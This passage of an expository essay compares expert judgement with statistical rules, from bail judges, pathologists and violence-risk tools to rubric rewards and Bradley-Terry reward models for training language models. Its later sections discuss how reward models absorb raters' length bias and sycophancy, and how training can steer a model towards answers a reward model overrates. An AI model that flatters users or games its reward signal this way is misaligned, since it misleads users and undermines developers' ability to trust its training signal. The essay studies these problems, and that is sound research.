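The researchers classed a judge as less skilled only when they estimated a probability of at least 90% that the judge did worse than the algorithm. They classed all the others as more skilled, so some judges in that group probably did worse than the algorithm too.

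Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. The differences in skill persisted, with judges' performance relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases correlating 0.64 with that in the second half, after adjusting for statistical noise. A court could in principle use such records to decide which judges may override the algorithm, but most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

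Much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, Angelova and colleagues fitted a new model to the judges' own release decisions, using only the information available to the original algorithm. The less skilled judges did worse than this model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had, which suggests that the other information they used mostly added noise. The more skilled judges beat the model, so they were probably using valid information that it lacked.

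The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably change.

In a survey, these judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Those last three look like ordinary cues that the algorithm's builders left out and could test. They are not broken legs, because poverty and addiction are common among defendants and neither settles whether a person will turn up in court. If they are ordinary cues, adding them to the score might shrink the skilled judges' advantage over the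 algorithm.

### Overrides in hiring and medicine, and a trial that favoured the judge

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found a similar pattern in hiring, according to Angelova and colleagues. Managers who often overrode the recommendations of a job test made worse hires overall. This kind of evidence must adjust well for differences between applicants, because a manager with few strong candidates might both override more and hire worse people. Selective labels are also a problem here.

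The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite have more mixed results. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how much patients stood to benefit did not justify most of the departures, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. Perhaps doctors know when a guideline doesn't fit, or perhaps they are as overconfident about their own families as the bail judges were about defendants.

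The results of a randomised trial of bail decisions are harder to reconcile with the mid-Atlantic study. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomly varied whether a judge received a pretrial risk tool's recommendations. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model made the decisions less accurate.

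The two studies may both be right, because they tested algorithms in different ways. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate equal to the judge's, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured how well decisions separated defendants who would offend from those who would not. By that measure, a tool that recommends cash bail too readily can do worse than a judge even if it ranks defendants better. Judges also differ so much in skill that a result from one court may not hold in another. The trial suggests that a court that hands decisions over to a tool needs a suitable cutoff as well as a good ranking.

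### Testing for knowledge that an algorithm lacks

Field studies of overrides mostly measure the net effect of an expert's knowledge and noise. Alur and colleagues applied a shuffling test to emergency doctors to detect the knowledge separately from the noise.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applies the same idea to diagnosing a partly collapsed lung from chest X-rays. A doctor who can tell apart patients with identical X-rays must have other information, perhaps from examining them.

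Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so the researchers use a looser definition of "the same". They first choose a family of models, such as all the models a hospital could realistically run. They then sort patients into groups within which no model in the family has more than a weak relationship with the outcome. Within each group, they fit a simple line that predicts the outcome *Y* from the expert's prediction *Ŷ*. If the models have no predictive power left in a group, then for any model in the family:

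$$\text{error using the expert} \;\le\; \text{error of the model} - 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)^2$$

The errors are average squared errors, as in the Brier score, and the covariance measures how much the expert's predictions and the outcomes vary together within the group. The 4 appears because the variance of predictions between 0 and 1 is at most one quarter.

In a group where half of the patients have the condition, the best a model can do is predict 0.5 for everyone, for an error of 0.25. A doctor says "yes" to half of the group, and 70% of those patients have the condition, compared with 30% of the rest. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so by the formula, using the doctor's answers can reduce the error by at least 4 × 0.10² = 0.04. Predicting 0.7 after a "yes" and 0.3 after a "no" gives an error of 0.21, a reduction of exactly 0.04.

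The covariance is squared, so a doctor who was reliably wrong within a group would help as much as one who was reliably right, because the fitted line would reverse her answers. The result therefore supports using an expert's opinion as a cue, but not letting her make the final decision.

In the X-ray task, the doctors did not beat the algorithms on average. But their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. This is more useful than knowing only who did better overall, because a hospital could ask doctors for a second opinion on those patients and leave the rest to the algorithm.

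Grouping also helped with the emergency patients who had bleeding in the gut. Sorting them by identical data had produced hundreds of groups, most of them tiny. Alur and colleagues instead used the family of all decision trees with at most three successive questions about a patient, which reduced more than 5,000 distinct patient profiles to seven groups. The doctors' decisions still added information that no such tree could supply. Their decisions were informative for high-risk patients and for patients near the score at which guidelines recommend admission, where a second opinion is most likely to change the decision.

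The choice of model family affects what such a result means. A doctor who beats every three-question tree may have noticed something the data don't record, such as that the patient looks grey. Or she may have combined four recorded facts in a way that a three-question tree can't, and a larger model could then replace her contribution. Only comparing patients with identical data rules out the second explanation.

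### Broken legs in AI answers

A reward model can have this kind of blind spot even though it processes the whole answer, because some decisive facts are not in the text. For example, a language model might answer a programming question clearly and courteously but recommend a software package that does not exist. The answer is useless despite having everything that raters usually like. This error is rare if most recommended packages exist, and anyone can check for it by looking up the name. A rater who tries to install the package will discover the error within a minute, but one who only reads the answer is in no better position than the reward model to notice it.

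Other decisive facts are in the text but have too little effect on the score. For example, a user might mention early in a long conversation that she is allergic to penicillin, and the final answer might suggest amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. A pharmacist would reject the answer at once. A hurried rater might miss the problem, and a reward model fitted to such raters' choices would probably fail to penalize it.

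A better model working from the same text could catch the allergy, but no model can reliably catch the missing package from the text alone. The same difference arises with the emergency doctors. A program that looks up package names can catch the missing package. Once developers know that such mistakes recur, they can add the lookup to the scoring, and the exception becomes an ordinary cue. They may have to add such checks repeatedly, because training can steer a language model towards answers that a reward model overrates.

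More AI judges won't reliably find the remaining cases, because models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes. In the X-ray study, Alur and colleagues found that human judgement added substantial predictive value even where several algorithms agreed. But those doctors may have known things about the patients that the X-rays did not show. Raters who see the same text as the AI judges and do no checking of their own may add much less.

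The user is often best placed to notice a broken-leg exception, because the user runs the code or knows what the contract says. Developers don't always hear about these exceptions. They also face a version of the selective-labels problem, because when a system drafts two answers and shows only the higher-scoring one, there is no record of whether the other would have worked.

The bail results are a reason not to let every rater overturn a score on a hunch. A developer could require anyone who overrules the model to make a specific claim that someone else can check, and then count how often the claim is true. A rater could cite "this package does not exist", for example, but not "this answer feels wrong". A scoring rule can also use the report of a missing package, so the rater doesn't have to decide what the whole answer is worth.

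## Studies in which people rate the parts and a rule adds them up

An expert usually observes the details of a case and combines them into an overall judgment. A rater who reports that a software package doesn't exist, and leaves the score to a rule, does only the observing. Delivery rooms have worked this way since the 1950s. Staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, then add the points to get the Apgar score. They have to examine the baby to judge its muscle tone, but they don't have to form an overall opinion of its health. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, cite the Apgar score as a famous success for a very simple rule.

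In a 1966 review, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, the psychologist Jack Sawyer built a grid from Meehl's distinction between collecting and combining information. He classified each method of prediction by who or what collected the information and who or what combined it.

| | An expert combines it | A rule combines it |
|---|---|---|
| **People collect the information** | An interviewer forms an impression and makes a forecast | The Apgar score |
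| **A test or record supplies it** | A psychologist reads a page of questionnaire scores | The salient factor score used in parole |

Sawyer sorted 45 studies in this way, with extra categories for methods that used both kinds of information. Combining by rule did better regardless of how the information was collected, and the best results came from giving a rule both human observations and test scores. So his review supports keeping people as observers and using a rule to combine the information.

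### Scoring a job candidate

Meijer and colleagues work through an invented example in which an employer is choosing a middle manager. Each candidate gets a score from 1 to 5 on an ability test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a scale based on life history and a structured interview. If several people conduct the interview, the employer averages their ratings. The decision-maker also rates their overall impression of each candidate from 1 to 5.

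| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Candidate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Conscientiousness | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Life history | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Interview | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Overall impression | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Sum of the first four** | 15 | 13 | 11 | 13.5 | 17 |
| **Sum with ability and interview doubled** | 22 | 20.5 | 16 | 19.5 | 25 |
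| **Sum of the first four plus impression** | 18 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

Candidate 5 comes first and candidate 3 last under all three rules, but on overall impression candidate 5 comes fourth and candidate 3 ties for first. The choice of weights matters much less than the choice between a rule and an overall impression, since doubling two of the weights only swaps candidates 2 and 4.

Mechanical synthesis, the method in the bottom row, treats the overall impression as one more score. The impression can then tip a close decision but can't outweigh everything else. According to Meijer and colleagues, this generally makes decisions neither better nor worse unless the impression gets a high weight, and it makes decision-makers feel more in control. *Making decisions from an interview* (2000) found a clearer benefit in a large database of structured interviews. A rule that combined the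 interviewers' ratings of separate traits predicted better than their global judgement, but using both was the most accurate, so the global judgement must have contained useful information that the rule didn't capture from the separate ratings.

The reverse order, in which the expert sees the rule's total and then adjusts it, has a worse record. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the winners of a baseball award. They learned that the player whose team finished higher in the league had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed that rule would have got 14 answers right. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. But researchers have tested this arrangement in only a few settings.

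Human judgement may do less harm if a statistical rule screens applicants first. At the University of Oregon, Dawes found that such a screen could have removed 55% of the applicants the psychology department rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The following year he secretly passed some screened-out applicants with unusual strengths to his colleagues on the admissions committee. They didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. This shows that the screen saved the committee work without changing its decisions, but not that those decisions were right.

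### Einhorn's biopsy study

Dawes argues that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He cites chess research in which grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at. Combining information is harder partly because it comes in different units. One graduate applicant might have an admission test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that strength on one measure can make up for weakness on the other, but few know how many test points are worth a tenth of a point in grade average.

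Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease separated the skill of rating the parts from the skill of combining them. Hodgkin's disease is a cancer of the lymphatic system that was untreatable at the time of these cases. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, all of whom had died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. The pathologists rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, and also gave an overall severity rating. Einhorn then developed formulas that predicted survival from the nine ratings, and validated them against actual survival times.

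The overall ratings did not predict survival time. Their correlations with it were all close to zero, and in some cases patients with supposedly worse disease lived slightly longer. The formulas' predictions had a modest but statistically significant relationship with survival, even though the formulas used only the nine ratings and the pathologists could see the whole slide. The pathologists' nine ratings therefore contained predictive information that their overall ratings did not capture.

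Noise alone probably doesn't explain this result. Suppose the best weighted sum of the nine ratings had correlated 0.30 with survival. A pathologist who used the right weights, but was only as consistent as Goldberg's typical psychologist, would have reached about 0.77 × 0.30 = 0.23. For their correlation to be near zero, the pathologists must have been far less consistent than that or have weighted the features in a way that had little to do with survival. If the weights were the problem, a model fitted to the overall ratings would have reproduced them and also predicted survival poorly.

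The comparison put the pathologists at a disadvantage in two ways. They rated severity, which is not quite the same as predicting months of survival. Einhorn also used survival records to set the formulas' weights, and there is no sign that the pathologists had similar feedback. His study shows that experts can record useful features and still make poor overall judgements. Whether simply adding up the nine ratings would have worked remains untested, since using equal weights requires knowing whether a higher rating on each feature predicts longer or shorter survival.

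Splitting a judgement into several ratings is not enough if each rating is itself a forecast. Dawes and colleagues report that Pennsylvania parole interviewers' four ratings of a prisoner's prospects and risks didn't predict how he behaved over the following year. The largest correlation was 0.06. A formula reached 0.22, which is still weak, using facts the interviewers also had: the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the last year.

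### When the expert scores the items but makes the final call

Forensic psychologists have developed a compromise called structured professional judgement. An assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors chosen from research, such as earlier violence or substance abuse, and rates whether each is present and how relevant it is to this person. The assessor then explains why and when the person might become violent and judges the overall risk, without using a formula to add up the ratings. Palo Alto University traces these tools to the 1990s, when their designers wanted to keep the research basis of actuarial tools and also help staff plan treatment and supervision.

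The best-known example is the HCR-20, which has 20 items covering a person's history, current clinical state and future circumstances. The usual actuarial alternative is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which assigns points to each item and uses a table to convert the total into a reoffending rate. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of such tools, covering 10,460 patients discharged from secure hospitals in 12 countries.

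The meta-analysis pooled the area under the curve (AUC) only from independent studies with more than 100 patients. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

| Tool | Number of studies | AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical items of the HCR-20 alone | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
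| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The equal results for the HCR-20 and the VRAG do not prove that a psychologist's final judgement is as good as a formula. Psychologists using the HCR-20 are supposed to make a judgement, but researchers studying it often add up its items instead, and an AUC based on those totals tests a formula. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to allow a real difference in either direction, and Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias.

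The historical items did at least as well on their own as the full HCR-20, though with only three studies the gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, the items about a patient's current state and plans add little to the prediction. They may still be useful for choosing treatment, because they describe things that treatment might change, unlike a criminal record.

Laura Guy's 2008 survey of 113 studies is more directly relevant to the final judgement. According to Palo Alto University, Guy found that structured professional judgement predicted about as well as actuarial tools, particularly when researchers used the assessors' own overall ratings instead of adding up the items. The 2012 meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two types of tool.

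Risk tools also beat unaided judgement in the 2025 meta-analysis, so these results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the tools' structure. Researchers have already chosen facts that predict violence, and the assessor has to consider all of them. It may then matter little whether a person or a formula combines them.

Einhorn's results seem to contradict this, because his pathologists also rated a set of features and judged severity overall, and their judgements failed. One possible reason is that the pathologists chose features they believed were important, whereas the designers of risk tools picked items that had already predicted violence in research. Another possible reason is that nearly every item on a risk tool indicates higher risk when present. An assessor who has marked 15 of 20 risk factors as present can conclude that the risk is high without a formula, and may be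 doing little more than roughly adding up the items.

Settling the matter would take an experiment in which some assessors judged cases unaided and others scored the items before judging the same cases. Researchers could then compare the second group's final judgements with the plain sum of that group's item scores. Comparing average results across studies can't separate the effect of the list from that of the formula as cleanly, because the studies differ in their patients and tools.

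### Rubrics as a training signal for AI

AI developers have adopted a similar method for questions whose answers no program can check. They write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide whether each answer meets each criterion. A fixed rule then turns these decisions into a score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used such scores to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions.

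The method starts with a question and a reference answer. A large language model uses the reference answer to draft between 7 and 20 criteria for that question, and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then writes several answers to the question. A second model, the checker, compares each answer with the criteria. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is:

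$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above average for that question. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

Suppose a parent asks what to give a feverish child with chickenpox. Doctors usually advise against aspirin and against ibuprofen, which may make serious skin infections more likely. A shortened rubric for this question might look like this.

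| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Suggests paracetamol | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a way to ease the itching | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.72** | **0.72** |

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with a simpler method, in which an AI judge gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. The best version of rubric training scored up to 31% higher than the simpler method in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 0.25 to about 0.33. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the gain was 7%.

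In the best version, the checker received the whole rubric and gave one overall mark without using the formula, much as an assessor using the HCR-20 rates the items and then judges the risk. This fits the suggestion that a good list matters more than the method of adding. But it is weak evidence against formulas in general, because the researchers chose the weights by hand rather than fitting them to records of which answers had helped people.

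The 31% gain also combines the advantage of rating the parts with the advantage of having more information. The rubrics contained information from the reference answers, which the judge in the simpler method never saw, so the comparison doesn't meet Meehl's condition that both methods use the same data. When the researchers gave a judge the reference answer and asked for a single mark, rubric training did only about as well or somewhat better. Much of the gain probably came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, which is useful to a developer but provides little evidence about whether rating the parts is better than rating the whole.

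HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. Doctors wrote the criteria, and a language model checks whether each answer meets them. Training on one set of checklists may help a model do well on another without making its advice any better for patients. The smaller gain on the science test is harder to explain this way, since its answers are either right or wrong.

### Where the comparison with Einhorn fails

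People examined the slides in Einhorn's study, but in rubric training a model examines the responses, and people at most choose the criteria or supply the reference answers. This moves the method from the top right-hand box of Sawyer's grid to the bottom right. Dawes thinks experts are good at deciding what to look for, so rubrics written by doctors keep a valuable human contribution. That contribution shrinks when a language model drafts the criteria.

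Einhorn's pathologists also rated every patient on the same nine features, and he knew how long each patient had lived, so the data could show if a feature had no bearing on survival. A rubric written for a single question has no such data, so nobody can fit its weights to outcomes. If its author forgets a criterion, that criterion gets a weight of zero, and the scores don't show the mistake. For example, a rubric that doesn't mention aspirin would not penalize an answer that recommends it.

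Adding points also assumes that meeting a criterion makes an answer better whatever else it contains. Dawes makes this a condition for his simple sums to work well, and it often holds for test scores and grades. It fails for the chickenpox question, where the two answers get the same score even though a helpful remark about itching does not make up for advice to take ibuprofen. A developer could give zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion, as long as whoever wrote the rubric has recognised which criteria are essential.

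Adding criteria to a rubric can make it less accurate. Meijer and colleagues warn that adding weak cues with equal weights can lower accuracy if one cue is much stronger than the others and the cues are strongly related. For example, suppose one criterion correlates 0.50 with the true quality of answers, another correlates 0.10, and the two correlate 0.30 with each other. If their scores are equally spread out, their sum correlates 0.60/√2.6, or about 0.37, with true quality, so the stronger criterion would be more accurate alone. Unequal weights can help, but choosing them requires some idea of which criteria matter most.

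The checker's random mistakes do less damage than its consistent ones. Suppose it judges each of ten equal criteria correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will then credit an answer that meets eight criteria with 7.4 on average, and one that meets four with 4.2. The gap narrows, but the better answer will still usually score higher. If the checker instead consistently counts "see a doctor if you're worried" as a list of warning signs, every answer with that phrase gets the points, and training can teach the model to include it. Repeating the check would give the same wrong result, but a nurse who read a sample of the credited answers could quickly spot the problem.

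## Reward models as models of human raters

A rater or model using a rubric judges an answer part by part. Most reward models are trained on cruder ratings, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

### From choices to scores

Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an early rating form with an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie. Before training, the developers reduced each rating to which answer the rater preferred. The preferred answer may not be good, because raters only compare the two answers and both may be wrong.

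To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B has the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0, raters are equally likely to choose either answer. With a gap of 1, 73% would choose the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, 88% would. Adding ten points to every answer's score would change none of these figures, so a score by itself doesn't show whether an answer is good.

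Suppose three answers to a question about wine stains score 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The formula predicts that 73% of raters will choose the first over the second, and 62% the second over the third. It also predicts that 82% will choose the first over the third, even if nobody has compared those two.

The model that produces the scores is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. For each recorded choice, training tries to reduce this penalty:

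$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

If A's score is currently 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 1.31 when the rater chooses B. Each choice also changes the gap, by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. A choice of A widens the gap by 0.27 units, and a choice of B narrows it by 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the increases and decreases almost cancel and the gap stays close to 1.

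In practice, raters may make only one choice per pair. Wu (2026) explains in *Aligning to Illusions* that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable, so one choice per pair is enough in theory. The model then has to pool raters' choices indirectly, by learning from what different people chose in similar comparisons.

### How this compares with Goldberg's equations

| | Goldberg's equations | A typical reward model |
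|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | One psychologist's ratings | Choices pooled from many raters |
| Input | 11 questionnaire scores | The text of the prompt and the answer |
| Form | A weighted sum | A neural network |
| Same case scored twice | Same result | Same result |
| Usually checked against | Recorded diagnoses | More raters' choices |

Neither kind of model learns from outcomes, and both remove the noise behind Goldberg's gains.

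A reward model should preserve more of its raters' sound judgement than a weighted sum does, because a neural network can learn that a joke improves a birthday message but spoils a letter of condolence. The same flexibility also lets it learn chance patterns in its training data. Goldberg had 78 patients for each weight he fitted, whereas the smaller of the two reward models that Wu trained had 86 million parameters and 160,800 training pairs. Prior training on ordinary text makes it practical to fit so many parameters with so few pairs, and Lambert notes that developers usually train on the pairs only once to limit overfitting.

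A reward model pools the judgments of many raters, so it resembles Goldberg's model of the composite judge, which was more accurate than the typical psychologist but slightly less accurate than the composite. By analogy, a reward model should be more accurate than one rater but less accurate than a panel of raters who all read the answer. But a panel can't read every answer that a training run produces, so a developer might reasonably accept the lower accuracy.

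### Do reward models beat their raters?

An early study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), came close to testing the first half of this prediction. It trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with a human labeller 66.5% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model therefore roughly matched a single rater, but did not beat one, on a kind of text it had not been trained on.

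If every pair were equally hard and raters' errors were independent, agreement of 66.9% would mean that each labeller picks the answer most people prefer about 79% of the time. By the same rough calculation, the model would do so about 78% of the time, and the majority of three labellers about 89%. Real panels gain less, because some pairs are hard for everyone. In the same study, taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

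Newer work on coding texts into categories also supports using panels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that individual language models generally agreed better with the majority vote of three human coders than with individual coders. A majority vote of several models also agreed better with individual coders than the average single model did.

*RLTHF* (2025) offers a more direct parallel to Goldberg's test, using a reward model to change the human choices it was trained on. The researchers trained the model on all the human choices in two public datasets, then reversed every choice where it scored the rejected answer higher. This changed 25% of the choices in one dataset and 20% in the other. They then trained language models on the original and the altered choices, and measured how often each model's answers beat those of the same starting model. The altered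 choices gave better results overall, so the reward model had apparently corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

Bootstrapping predicts this result, but wins over another model's answers were themselves judged by preference rather than by an independent outcome. The choices also came from many people, so the gain may come from pooling their judgments rather than from making any one rater more consistent. To copy Goldberg's design, researchers would have to fit a separate reward model to each rater, then score the raters, the models and the panel as a whole against something no rater had supplied, such as whether a program ran. No published experiment appears to have done this.

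### How often raters agree

Older figures suggest that two people choosing between AI answers usually agree about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

Raters find it harder to agree when they score answers on a scale than when they choose between them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), annotators scored answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a scoring guide and a reference answer. Two annotators gave the same score only 52.2% of the time, and in 17.1% of cases their scores differed by more than two points.

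Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. All three annotators then agreed on 75% of yes-or-no judgements, up from 61%.

Agreement can also be much lower. In 2026, Wu recruited 50 people online to compare answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, while the original researchers and annotators had agreed with each other 63% of the time. Shen and colleagues found that many pairs in this dataset contain two very similar answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

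Benchmarks can hide this uncertainty. *Multimodal RewardBench* leaves out comparisons on which the three annotators all gave different verdicts or the majority saw a tie, so a high score shows agreement with people on the clearer cases. Other benchmarks don't use human labels. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) relies on a language model's judgements of 2,400 answers, and three other language models then judged the same answers. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether an answer was faithful to its sources. But 86% of the answers got the label "fully supported", and judges who assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree about 74% of the time.

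A reward model's scores may not reflect disagreement among raters. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, the gap between the two scores should be only 0.41 under the Bradley-Terry model. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated the two answers about as widely when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

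### Random errors and shared preferences

Low agreement among raters does little harm if their errors are random. For example, 80% of careful raters might choose a short, correct answer over a long, wrong one. If 30% of all choices are then reversed by accident, the short answer still gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of them. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the correct answer still scores higher.

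Now suppose that nobody makes accidental errors, but raters like long answers so much that only 38% choose the short one. The table shows how often the majority would favour the better answer in each situation.

| Choices collected | 30% reversed at random | Shared taste for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 25 | 89% | 11% |
| 101 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

More data corrects raters' random errors but makes a mistake they share almost certain to prevail. Cronbach and Gleser warned about this problem.

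Experiments with artificial errors mostly support the first column. In 2024, Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Because guessing scores 50%, keeping 79% can mean losing nearly all of a model's advantage over chance. A model that had been right 65% of the time, for example, would then be right 51% of the time. Most results were nearer the top of the range, however, and the models mainly became less confident rather than reversing their rankings.

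*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which had been changed by random noise. Reward models still improved with size along much the same curve as with clean labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that noisy labels need more comparisons before the errors average out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of its training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were.

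*PaTaRM* (2025), however, reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model got steadily worse as random errors increased, and fell to chance under heavy corruption. Random errors can also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. When Wu reversed 30% of the HH-RLHF labels at random, the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61%, but the correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29, plausibly because length is easy to learn even from poor labels, whereas accuracy is not. A developer looking only at the accuracy figure might miss this change.

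Real raters are more likely to make errors when two answers are close. Wu tested an extreme version of this by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest in score. The resulting model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels, compared with 20% when the reversals were random. Reversing every close pair isn't noise in the sense used here, because all the errors on similar pairs go in the same direction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that accuracy fell sharply when the chance of a reversal depended on features of the answers, such as their length.

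### Length and flattery

The summarisation study of 2020 measured a bias towards length directly. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. The model preferred them 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people did so 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model's rate fell to 62.6%, while the people's fell only to 76.4%. The model's bias towards length was therefore stronger than its raters'.

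Flattery, or "sycophancy", is harder to spot. It includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues examined existing human choices and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such a preference makes a Bradley-Terry model score agreeable answers higher on average than other answers. Such score gaps were common in their computational experiments.

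Lambert adds two more biases that can pass from raters to models: a preference for certain formatting and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities shifted their preferences.

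Replacing the human raters doesn't automatically remove these biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma chose between answers, guided by a written set of principles, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each rubric item, which makes it unusually easy to compare with Goldberg's equations. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy.

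As a remedy, they refitted the model with the weights on desirable behaviour constrained to be zero or above and those on undesirable behaviour constrained to be zero or below. People therefore chose the sign of each weight, as they had for Dawes's random weights, and the data determined only its size. This works for faults that somebody has thought to put in the rubric, but a typical reward model has no separate weight for flattery that a developer could constrain.

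Another approach is to correct for unreliable raters before fitting the scores. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, from a 2024 workshop, adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well each rater is likely to judge a given comparison. In a test with raters who were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods. But its users need a good idea of what raters know, which may be no easier to find out than which answers are right.

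### Ratings without a settled preference

The argument so far has assumed that raters have preferences and that their choices reveal them with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question this. They draw on six decades of research on surveys, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

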